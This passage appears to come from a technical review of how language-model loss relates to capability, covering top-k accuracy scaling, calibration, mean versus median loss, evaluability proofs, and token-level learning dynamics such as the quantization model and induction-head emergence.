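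Yue and colleagues measured 24 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. Their texts included Wikipedia, Australian legal documents, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and the HumanEval programming tasks. For small k, they found that

−ln(top-k accuracy) = c · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, and c and α are positive constants. The table shows the results for two families on Wikipedia, with the ordinary loss for comparison.

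| Measure | Pythia: exponent α | Pythia: R² | GPT-2: exponent α | GPT-2: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.087 | 0.993 | 0.058 | 0.965 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.079 | 0.992 | 0.056 | 0.983 |
| Top-10 accuracy | 0.134 | 0.993 | 0.093 | 0.982 |
| Top-100 accuracy | 0.196 | 0.995 | 0.126 | 0.979 |
| Top-500 accuracy | 0.242 | 0.994 | 0.133 | 0.950 |
| Top-2,500 accuracy | 0.292 | 0.993 | 0.084 | 0.826 |
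| Top-10,000 accuracy | 0.306 | 0.986 | −0.090 | 0.915 |

For example, suppose a Pythia model has a top-1 accuracy of 40%, which has a negative log of 0.916. Making the model ten times larger multiplies this by 10^(−0.079), or 0.834, which gives 0.764 and an accuracy of 46.6%. If the same model has a top-100 accuracy of 95%, the same increase in size raises it to 96.8%, using the larger exponent for top-100 accuracy.

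Yue and colleagues take the larger exponents to mean that top-100 accuracy is easier to improve than top-1 accuracy. In this example, however, top-1 accuracy gains 6.6 percentage points and top-100 accuracy gains only 1.8. The exponent measures how quickly the logarithm shrinks relative to its starting value, which is already small for top-100 accuracy.

Unpredictable text may also help explain why the exponents grow with k. If the next token is one of two, with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, no model can exceed a top-1 accuracy of 60%, so −ln(top-1 accuracy) can't fall below 0.511. Top-2 accuracy can reach 100% on the same text, so its floor is zero. A higher floor makes the fitted exponent of a pure power law smaller, and the floor gets lower as k increases. The floor also means that the law for top-1 accuracy can't continue indefinitely, for the same reason as the law for error-entropy.

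### Where the law breaks down

The law fails when k approaches the size of the vocabulary. With k at 20,000 or 30,000 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, the points scatter widely, and larger GPT-2 models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. Yue and colleagues suspect noise. When k is this large, nearly every correct token is among the top k for every model, so the result depends on a few odd tokens.

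The fits are not all good at smaller k either. Yue and colleagues report in the text an R² of at least 0.97 on all the datasets for k from 10 to 100, but some values in their detailed results are lower. For k = 100 on HumanEval, R² is 0.947 for GPT-2, 0.966 for OPT and 0.968 for Pythia. On GitHub code, which they added as a further check, R² for GPT-2 is 0.885 at k = 10 and 0.770 at k = 100.

GPT-2's results on GitHub help explain the one case where error-entropy clearly did better than the loss. The fit is good for top-1 accuracy, with an R² of 0.959, so larger GPT-2 models rank the correct token first more often. By k = 2,500, the R² has dropped to 0.083, apparently because the larger models still rank some correct tokens thousands of places down. These tokens have very small probabilities and therefore very high losses, so a few of them can hide an improvement on the rest. They affect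 rank-based measures less, which is an advantage on text unlike the training data.

Except for GPT-2 on GitHub, top-1 accuracy scales hardly any better than the loss, and their R² values differ by at most 0.02 in every combination of model family and text. The exponents are often close too. Yue and colleagues think this similarity points to a deeper theory, and they offer a first attempt at one. They assume the ranks of the correct tokens follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of the rank. They estimate the centre and width of this curve from Pythia models of different sizes, then use them to calculate both the loss and top-1 accuracy. The calculated loss and accuracy follow power laws with exponents that differ by less than 0.02.

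The calculation is closely related to error-entropy, although Yue and colleagues don't say so. They compute the loss as the Shannon entropy of the lognormal distribution over ranks. In effect, this assumes that self-alignment and confidence are both zero, which makes the loss equal to error-entropy. The calculation shows that one family of rank distributions can produce both power laws. It doesn't explain why the distribution changes with model size as it does, because its centre and width come from measurements of existing models.

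Top-k accuracy on HumanEval or HotpotQA is also different from success on those benchmarks. Yue and colleagues used the benchmarks as texts and counted how often the model ranked the correct next token highly, given all the earlier tokens of the text. A model that has to write a program itself continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes, and the program then has to pass tests. Patel and colleagues did use top-5 accuracy on expert solutions to rank models, but they combined it with other measures, so the success can't be credited to token ranks alone.

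## Calibration, confidence and rare large errors

Token ranks leave out a model's probabilities. Weather forecasters have long used a different way to split a forecast's score, which keeps the probabilities. One part of the score depends on whether the stated probabilities match how often events happen, and the other on how well the forecasts distinguish between different situations.

### Calibration and refinement

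A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she states a 70% chance of rain. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived a split for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule that gives the best expected score only to someone who states the true probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is such a rule. To apply the split, one groups all the occasions on which the model made the same forecast q, and finds the frequencies π with which each outcome then occurred. The loss is

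L = average of H(π) + average of KL(π‖q)

The first term is usually called refinement and the second is the calibration error. For both, lower is better.

Suppose the next token is always A or B. The model makes one of two forecasts, each in half of the contexts.

| Stated probability of A | Frequency of A | Loss | Refinement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
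| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.611 | 0.077 |

Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 would remove the calibration error and require no further knowledge of the language. Calibration alone also requires very little ability. A model that ignored the context and always gave A a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on this text, with a loss of 0.693.

Refinement is a more promising measure of capability, because improving it requires forecasts that distinguish between more contexts. The contexts in the first row might be a mix of some where A is certain and others where A has a probability of 40%, and a better model would tell them apart. The reducible loss is therefore the calibration error plus the loss from distinctions that the model fails to make. Bröcker shows that if one forecaster's predictions contain all the information in another's, its refinement is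 at least as good. Its total score can still be worse if it is poorly calibrated.

The split by rank groups tokens by the rank of the correct token, which is known only after that token appears, whereas Bröcker's groups depend only on the forecast. Pooling by rank can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a model gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.6 the other half. If the top choice is right 60% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, the calibration error is 0.269 nats, but self-alignment, the closest term in the rank split, is only 0.028 nats.

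Bröcker's terms are hard to measure for a language model because a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary almost never makes exactly the same forecast twice. According to *CONTESTS* (2024), earlier studies of calibration in language modelling had looked only at top predictions or at aggregates such as the entropy rate, and no known study had addressed the full distribution.

### Calibration over a whole text

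In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) study one such aggregate. They call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it writes equals its loss on human text. Text tends to be incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

This compares two quantities and is not a part of the loss. If a model is calibrated in Bröcker's sense, its loss on human text equals the average entropy of its forecasts on that text. But when the model generates text, each token becomes context for the next, so it can drift into contexts unlike any human text.

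Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model that memorizes m tokens. The i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The model writes by sampling from the tokens it memorized, but once it writes a token that occurred only once in training, it derails and its output becomes highly unpredictable. The probability of writing such a token at any step is

C · m^(1/α − 1)

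where C depends only on α. With α = 1.5, ten times as much data cuts this probability by more than half. With α = 1.1, it cuts it by only 19%, because a larger sample keeps turning up new rare tokens.

To see whether real models behave this way, the researchers had 19 base models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, continue 5,000 passages from each of three collections. They fitted a power law to the gap between entropy and loss as a function of model size.

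| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The gap is therefore predictable but hardly shrinks on ordinary text, even though larger models write better. If it were used to measure capability, large and small models would score almost the same.

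The results roughly agree with the theory, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three collections are too few to establish the link between α and the measured exponents. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which is only possible if α is above 1, so it does not strictly apply to Wikipedia. α also does not explain why newer model families improve faster on the same text. The researchers suspect that changes in training data are the cause, but only Pythia's training details are public.

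### Small errors in long texts

An error that barely changes the loss can still spoil generated text, especially if the text is long. If a model has a 0.1% chance at each step of writing a token that derails the text, 64% of its texts would derail within 1,024 tokens. If this error rate scaled as model size to the power −0.05, a model ten times larger would have an 11% lower error rate, and 60% of its texts would still derail.

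The measurements show the same pattern. On human text, the loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage. On the models' own text, entropy started near the loss and then rose. Except on code, it rose about as fast for large models as for small ones.

Developers get long, coherent text from these models by suppressing unlikely tokens, for example by lowering the temperature, or by instruction tuning (further training on following instructions). Cao and colleagues found that both methods lower the entropy and raise the loss on human text. The temperature that closed the gap between entropy and loss was similar across model sizes. In these cases individual texts get better while the loss rises, because the loss also measures diversity, meaning how much of human writing the model still gives a reasonable probability.

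This trade-off may be avoidable. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already proved that a model's entropy rate can be corrected without making its perplexity worse, but its method has to normalize over every possible text. Cao and colleagues prove that a faster method exists if we can train accurate predictors of how much entropy will follow each candidate token. The method lowers the probability of tokens that lead to unpredictable continuations. It is still impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every step and every token in the vocabulary.

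The loss on human examples also doesn't measure how a model distributes the rest of its probability. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) point out in *Entropy Regularization* that two models can give an expert's solution the same probability but differ in how much they give to wrong solutions. If both give it 0.4, the first might divide the remaining 0.6 among other correct solutions, while the second divides it among wrong ones. Sampling would then succeed every time with the first model and only 40% of the time with the second.

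### Confidence against accuracy

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out how confidence and accuracy combine in the simplest case. A model chooses between two options and always states the same confidence c in its choice. If its accuracy is a, its loss is

L = −a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

The table applies this formula to four invented models and adds Bröcker's split, assuming that each model is equally accurate whichever option it chooses.

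| Accuracy | Stated confidence | Loss | Refinement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.640 | 0.500 | 0.140 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.551 | 0.325 | 0.226 |

The model in the second row is more accurate than the one in the first but has a higher loss. At 95% confidence, it would need 81% accuracy to match the first model's loss. Underconfidence also raises the loss. The last model is the most accurate, but it has a higher loss than the third because it is far too underconfident. Refinement ranks all four models by accuracy, although that is easy here because each model has only one level of confidence.

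Veličković and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice by training a transformer to determine whether the number of ones in a string of up to 16 bits is odd. Across checkpoints, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94 on new strings of similar length, so lower loss went with higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The checkpoint with the best accuracy on these long strings had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident. Transformers are known to handle longer strings poorly on this task, so the differences in accuracy may have been small. Even so, loss on the long strings would have been a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint.

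### Errors that disappear in the average

The same paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proves that a model can get an answer wrong while its average loss on that answer is almost zero. The task is to copy a string of bits. The theorem assumes:

- a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, whose position encoding meets a technical condition that most current methods satisfy
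- greedy decoding
- a floor above zero for the model's probabilities
- an infinite string whose every beginning the model copies correctly, giving each bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, with γ below 1/2

Then for any margin ε and every large enough length N, the model copies some string of N bits wrongly with an average loss below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If γ is zero, the average loss on these strings approaches zero as they get longer.

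The proof changes one bit in a long string that the model copies correctly. By an earlier theorem, changing such a small fraction of the input hardly affects the output probabilities, so the model still writes the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. If no probability is below one in a million, the loss on that bit is at most 13.8 nats. Averaged over 10,000 bits, that is at most 0.0014 nats.

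Veličković and colleagues tested this with strings of zeros and the same strings ending in a 1. They used a small transformer trained to copy and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google. As the strings grew longer, the losses on the two kinds of string converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

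The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not that they are common. It also doesn't compare two models, so it can't show that the one with the lower loss is worse. If a model copies a bit wrongly, it must have assigned the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its total loss on the string is at least 0.69 nats, however long the string is. Averaging over a long string can make that loss look negligible. Someone choosing a model for long tasks where every token matters should therefore compare total losses over whole answers, or check the answers directly.

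### Errors that dominate the average

Over a whole test set, a few very large errors can have the opposite effect. In the earlier three-token text, lowering the second token's probability from 0.25 to 0.01 more than doubles the mean loss but leaves the median at 0.693. The median is not a component of the loss because it is neither a term in a split nor an average.

In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) compared mean and median loss while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 120 invented facts. They wrote 30 questions about each fact, trained on 20 of them and tested on the other ten. Between the fourth and twelfth passes through the data, the mean loss on the test answers rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346. Recall stayed near its peak, falling from 87.7% to 84.8%. Over all 12 passes, the median loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate, compared with 0.27 for the mean.

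The largest losses came mostly from fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model predicted a question mark instead of the answer. It could still answer other questions about the same facts, so the high loss reflected a problem with the question format.

However, the mean would have been the better guide to when to stop training. It was lowest after the fourth pass, when recall was highest. The median kept falling after recall began to decline, and was lowest after the twelfth pass, at 0.0001. A median this close to zero shows only that the model gave at least half the tokens a probability close to 1, so it contains very little information about the remaining mistakes.

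The researchers' other experiment supports the median more strongly. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on simple children's stories, then used it to teach student models of the same size. Some students learned to match all of the teacher's probabilities, while others learned to match only the probabilities of its top 40, 15 or 5 tokens. Another language model rated the students' stories from 1 to 5.

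| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student had the worst mean loss and the best rating, although its lead over the teacher was within the margin of error. The 10% of tokens on which its loss was above 5 nats made up at least 38% of its mean loss. Across 15 checkpoints of the teacher and students, the rank correlation with the rating was −0.91 for median loss and −0.19 for mean loss.

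Training only on the teacher's top tokens probably has much the same effect as suppressing unlikely tokens during sampling, which improves typical text but reduces diversity. The ratings covered stories one at a time, so they would not reveal a loss of diversity. Among 18 checkpoints trained without a teacher, which differed only in size, learning rate and length of training, the mean loss predicted the ratings about as well as the median loss, with a rank correlation of −0.98. The mean failed only when a change in the training objective made typical tokens easier to predict and rare ones harder. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the mean, median and 95th percentile, and looking more closely when they disagree.

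### Can a sample reveal the loss?

A single token can dominate the mean loss because the loss on a token has no upper limit. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that the loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to any text in the sample. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses observed token frequencies as its probabilities. The model's divergence from the true distribution is infinite until every possible token has appeared.

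A test sample may not reveal a model's true average loss. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) call a measure of quality evaluable if a score computed from enough samples will almost always rank two models correctly, up to a small error. They prove that KL divergence is not evaluable, even if the ranking is allowed to be off by any constant factor. The same holds for cross-entropy loss, which differs from KL divergence only by the entropy of the text.

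The proof uses two models that assign the same probability to every document except two very rare ones, X and Y. The first model assigns X a probability of one in a billion and Y a probability smaller by a factor of e^M. The second model swaps these two probabilities. If human text follows the first model exactly, the second has a divergence of about M divided by a billion, which is 10 nats if M is ten billion. But a sample of a million documents has a 99.9% chance of containing neither X nor Y, in which case it can't be used to tell which model is right.

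The result depends on probabilities that can be arbitrarily small. A language model's output formula never gives an exact zero, but it sets no minimum probability. Developers can add one by mixing in a uniform distribution over the vocabulary with a weight of one in a million. This raises the loss by at most 0.000001 nats per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, no token can then have a loss above 24.6 nats. For documents of 1,000 tokens, M can be at most 24,600, and the divergence in the example shrinks to 0.00002 nats.

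With such a floor, a large enough sample gives a reliable estimate of the true loss. In the worst case, estimating the loss per token to within 0.01 nats with 95% confidence would take about 11 million documents of equal length. If the average loss typically varied by 0.5 nats from document to document, about 10,000 would normally be enough.

Researchers may not know the upper limit of the loss. *CELEUS* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate language models with fewer labelled examples, used the largest loss observed in its data instead. It therefore presents its cross-entropy results as an empirical comparison, not as confirmation of its theoretical guarantee.

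Even with a floor, the loss is not a good measure of overall similarity to human text. Aiyer and colleagues prove that perplexity can rank models wrongly by total variation distance, unless at least one of them is very close to the true distribution. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose one token follows a context 99% of the time and another follows it 1% of the time. A model that gives the rarer token a probability of one in a billion has misplaced 1% of the probability, and its loss is 0.151 nats above the minimum. A model that gives the rarer token 15% has misplaced 14%, but its loss is lower, at 0.124 nats above the minimum.

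## Smooth totals made of abrupt single-token changes

The loss is an average over tokens, so the finest possible split treats each token's loss as a separate component. These components can be very specific. After "2534 + 7261 =", for example, the loss on the next token depends largely on whether the model can add. But single-token losses behave very differently from their average, which some researchers think is smooth only because it combines a huge number of sudden improvements.

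### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory of this kind. It assumes that models learn discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first. The theory also assumes that some quanta are needed far more often than others, with the share of tokens that need the k-th most common quantum following a power law:

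p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Here α is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each token needs exactly one quantum, and its loss is b if the model lacks that quantum and a if the model has it. A model with the n most common quanta then has the loss

L = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + constant · n^(−α)

The last step replaces the sum with an integral, and the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α.

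If α is 1, for example, the most common quantum accounts for 61% of tokens, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. A model that has learned the ten most common quanta lacks the right one for 5.8% of tokens, and a model that has learned the top 100 lacks it for 0.6%. Learning ten times as many quanta therefore cuts the reducible loss almost tenfold, even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

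Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, which gives a scaling law in model size with exponent α. For data, they assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, which gives an exponent of α/(α+1). The loss should therefore fall more slowly with data than with size. Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents roughly fit this prediction, but the data exponent is larger than the size exponent in the *Chinchilla Scaling* refit and in Kaplan and colleagues' measurements. Michaud and colleagues consider the existing measurements too messy to confirm or refute the theory.

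They also built an artificial task that satisfies their assumptions, with 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, a small network reads 100 bits and has to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the total loss fell smoothly along a power law. Rarer subtasks took longer to learn, but a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long, whereas the theory predicts ten.

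### Single tokens in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss on about ten million tokens for seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law in size with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model because it did not fit the trend.

The most common loss on a single token was close to zero, and larger models reached that level on more tokens. These tokens contributed little to the average loss, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats).

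On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes. They call these tokens polygenic and suggest that each benefits from several quanta learned at different scales. This makes the theory hard to test, because it can explain a sudden drop with one quantum and a gradual decline with many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sudden drops could also be noise, since there was only one training run at each size.

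They also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 well-predicted tokens by which parameter changes would lower the loss on each. In one group, the tokens continued a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that group sizes fall as a power of rank, with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true exponent was −1.4.

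### A learning time for every token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed single tokens much more closely. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the loss on each token:

loss(x) = final level + Δ · [1 − σ(λ · (x − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the position along a scale, such as the number of training steps, and Δ is the total drop in loss. The learning time τ is the point where half of the drop has happened. If a token's loss goes from 4.0 to 0.5 nats, for example, it is 2.25 nats at τ. A larger λ makes the drop more sudden, and the middle 80% of the drop spans a length of 4.4/λ along x.

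Wang and colleagues applied this method to more than 110 training runs along three axes.

| Axis | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters, plus two repeat runs | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs of a model with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 variants, from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

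The study's largest model had 6 billion parameters and its longest training run used 300 billion tokens, but these were separate runs. In the paper's examples from repeat runs, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same point in training every time, which makes noise a less likely explanation for the sudden drops.

On each axis, models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. On average, books, papers and general web text came first and code came last. Common tokens came before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a short context came before those that require a long one.

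Wang and colleagues then tested whether learning times alone could reproduce the total loss curve. The slope of a sigmoid is a bump centred on τ. They averaged the bumps of all the tokens into a single shape, placed a copy at each token's learning time, and added up the copies. The sum closely matched the slope of the measured loss curve on all three axes. In smaller models with other data and tokenizers, the R² was between 0.955 and 0.988.

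This is good evidence that the timing of the drops determines the shape of the total curve, but weaker evidence of how abrupt each drop is. If learning times are spread over a much wider range than a single bump, widening or narrowing each bump without changing its area barely changes the sum.

An experiment with artificial data provides more direct evidence about timing. Models trained to do arithmetic with expressions of ten lengths learned the short ones first. When all ten lengths were equally common, the total loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of along a power law. Changing how often the models saw each length was enough to change the shape of the curve.

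### Changing when models learn

Learning times can also help researchers choose training data. Wang and colleagues trained a reference model, estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens, and ranked text samples by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data.

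The gain was measured in loss, not in performance on tasks, so the result doesn't show that the model became more capable. In the arithmetic task, giving the model more of the examples it was about to learn made it learn them earlier. A token's learning time therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the token, which makes learning times less suitable for comparing models from different developers.

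### Steps or power laws?

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a study presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, found a different pattern in single tokens. It measured the loss on each validation token after training OLMo-2, an open model, on several amounts of data. The individual curves were noisy and had no obvious common shape, but power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well.

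The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a sigmoid can look like a power law. Suppose a token's loss falls from 4 to 1 along a sigmoid, with the middle 80% of the drop spread over 4.4 doublings of the data. Seven measurements, each taken after twice as much data as the last, might give losses of 3.86, 3.64, 3.19, 2.50, 1.81, 1.36 and 1.14. A power law fits these values with an R² of 0.97. With noise added, seven points would not be enough to tell which formula is correct.

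Polygenic tokens would blur the distinction further, since several small drops in a row look like a gradual decline. The choice of examples also matters, because Wang and colleagues reject power laws for single tokens mainly on the basis of example curves, and they picked tokens with a clear signal for their larger set of examples. They have released the loss curves of a million tokens, so other researchers could fit both formulas to the same tokens and compare the errors on points left out of the fit.

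### Averaging ten steps or a thousand

Whatever the exact shape of the single-token curves, the workshop study found a clean power law only after averaging over enough tokens. A toy calculation shows why. Each token has a loss of 1 before its learning time and 0 afterwards, and the learning times follow a power law, so that every tenfold increase in scale halves the share of tokens still to be learned. The table compares the average loss over 1,000 tokens with the average over ten, with learning times spaced as evenly as this law allows.

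| Scale | Power law | Average of 1,000 tokens | Average of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0 |

The average of 1,000 tokens falls in steps of 0.001 and stays close to the power law. The average of ten tokens doesn't change between scales of about 550 and 21,000, and then drops to zero. A developer whose models all fell within that range would see no improvement in the ten-token average over a 38-fold increase in scale.

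Real learning times aren't evenly spaced, which makes small groups even less predictable. If the times are independent random draws from the same power law, about 125 of the 1,000 tokens remain unlearned at a scale of 1,000, give or take 10. With ten tokens, there is a 26% chance that the model has learned them all and a 12% chance that at least three remain unlearned.

More specific components of the loss thus tend to be less predictable. This is a problem for any method that selects a few relevant tokens, including methods that fit token weights to benchmark scores.

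### The limits of the trade-off

The calculation treats learning times as independent, but many tokens may depend on the same skill. If a model suddenly learns to add, its loss drops on every addition problem at once, and averaging over a million such problems doesn't smooth the curve. The smoothness of the total therefore depends more on how many separate things the model has to learn than on the number of tokens.

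This also means that a component can be fairly specific and still be smooth. Mathematical text, for instance, requires many skills, which a model probably learns at different times. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) studies groups of texts at this intermediate level, covering academic knowledge, varieties of English and questions about AI risk. It assumes that the error on each group follows its own power law. The ratio of two groups' errors then follows a power law too, so one can forecast whether the gap between them will widen or narrow.

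Improvements on different tokens can also interfere with each other. *Training dynamics underlying language model scaling laws* describes zero-sum learning, in which changes that would lower the loss on some examples raise it on others. This may be why the loss of many models starts to fall more slowly early in training. A component of the loss could then get worse while the total improves, and its own past values would not be enough to forecast it.

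A specific, smooth component of the loss also may not measure the intended skill. *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026) trained models to find the two prime factors of a number. For factors of 24 or more bits, the loss of a model with 325 million parameters closely followed power laws that levelled off between 0.370 and 0.376. A model can reach a loss of about 0.375 by getting local patterns of the arithmetic right without factoring. The curve was therefore predictable because the model was approaching the lowest loss it could reach without the skill. Extrapolating the curve would not show whether a larger model could learn to factor, or when.

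### Can learning times be forecast?

If researchers could predict when a model will learn something, abrupt changes would be much less of a problem. They have done this for induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely to come next. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that these heads start to form after about

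N = 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

training tokens, where B is the number of passages the model processes before each update and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, that is about 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of passages raises it to 71 million.

Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The number of tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million, and a correlation over such a wide range can be high even if some individual predictions are far off. The formula doesn't include model size, which made no significant difference, so induction heads can't explain why larger models trained in the same way are more capable. Researchers could fit the formula only because they already knew about these heads and could look for them in finished models.

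The order in which language models learn skills is easier to predict than when they learn them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested nine models from four families on 91 simple tasks during training. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when the model's accuracy on each first exceeded a fixed threshold. The rank correlation between two models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81, even though the times varied. Models mostly learned combined tasks after the tasks they were made of.

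The agreement disappeared when they defined the threshold relative to each model's best score. They also placed all the tasks a model never learned last in its ranking, which raises the correlation if the models fail at the same tasks. Wang and colleagues found a similarly stable order in their arithmetic task. Between two training mixtures, the correlation was 0.87 among examples that both models learned, but the order was less consistent for examples learned late. These late examples matter most for forecasting because they include those that current models are only just learning.

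Liu and colleagues also predicted a combined task's accuracy over the course of training without using that task's scores, with a mean R² of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. These predictions are not forecasts of future abilities, because each one uses the model's accuracy on other tasks measured at the same point in training. The method also needs examples that the model already answers correctly, because it compares the internal signals behind successful answers.

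Another approach, suggested by Michaud and colleagues, is to estimate how often a skill would help to predict the training text. In their artificial task, a subtask's rarity predicted its learning time fairly well, but the exact relationship matters a lot for long extrapolations. For a skill 1,000 times rarer than a known one, the theory predicts a learning time 1,000 times as long, while the measured trend gives about 270 times. The subtasks were also all equally complex, unlike real skills, and nobody knows how to count the tokens that would benefit from a skill no model has yet.

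Forecasting the loss on whole text samples is more practical than forecasting it on single tokens. In a second data-selection experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted power laws to the losses on individual samples and extrapolated them to decide what the model should train on next. Training reached the same loss about 1.12 times as fast, so the forecasts were evidently good enough to be useful. But they were for averages over whole samples, which again makes them less specific.

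### Progress before the loss falls

A model can still be learning while its loss is flat. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers or finding the shortest path through a network. They measured the loss only on the answers. As they increased compute, six of the tasks showed a clear slow phase followed by a rapid drop in loss. When the models added binary numbers, for example, the loss stayed roughly constant and then fell to almost zero.

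To see what happened during the slow phase, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a given quantity from the network's internal signals. For addition, one such quantity is the carry, the bit that moves to the next column. The probes could detect some carries before the loss fell. They call quantities that can be detected this early "quiet features".

They then tested whether the models used these features by removing the corresponding part of the internal signal. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.031, while removing a random part had almost no effect. Removing another feature, which stores one bit of the first number, made no difference in 16-bit addition but raised the loss to 0.789 in 32-bit addition.

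These addition models could already add, since their starting losses were near zero. The test therefore shows that finished models rely on some of the features, but not that early versions of those features caused the later drop. Many quiet features became harder to detect after the drop, perhaps because the models had switched to a different method.

If the overall loss on the answers is flat, giving some tokens more weight helps only if the loss on those tokens is already falling. Otherwise, researchers have to look inside the network. A probe can detect progress before the loss falls, but they must know which intermediate quantity to look for. That is easy for binary addition, where the algorithm is known, and much harder for writing a proof or finding a flaw in a program.

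## Selecting and weighting tokens to match a capability

To measure a particular capability, such as programming or finding information in a long document, researchers can average the loss over only the tokens that seem to require it, or give those tokens more weight. Some researchers choose the tokens by a simple rule, such as taking all text on one subject. Others use benchmark scores to choose them, which can make the measure match those scores more closely but makes it harder to tell whether the measure reflects anything else.

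### Loss on text from one domain

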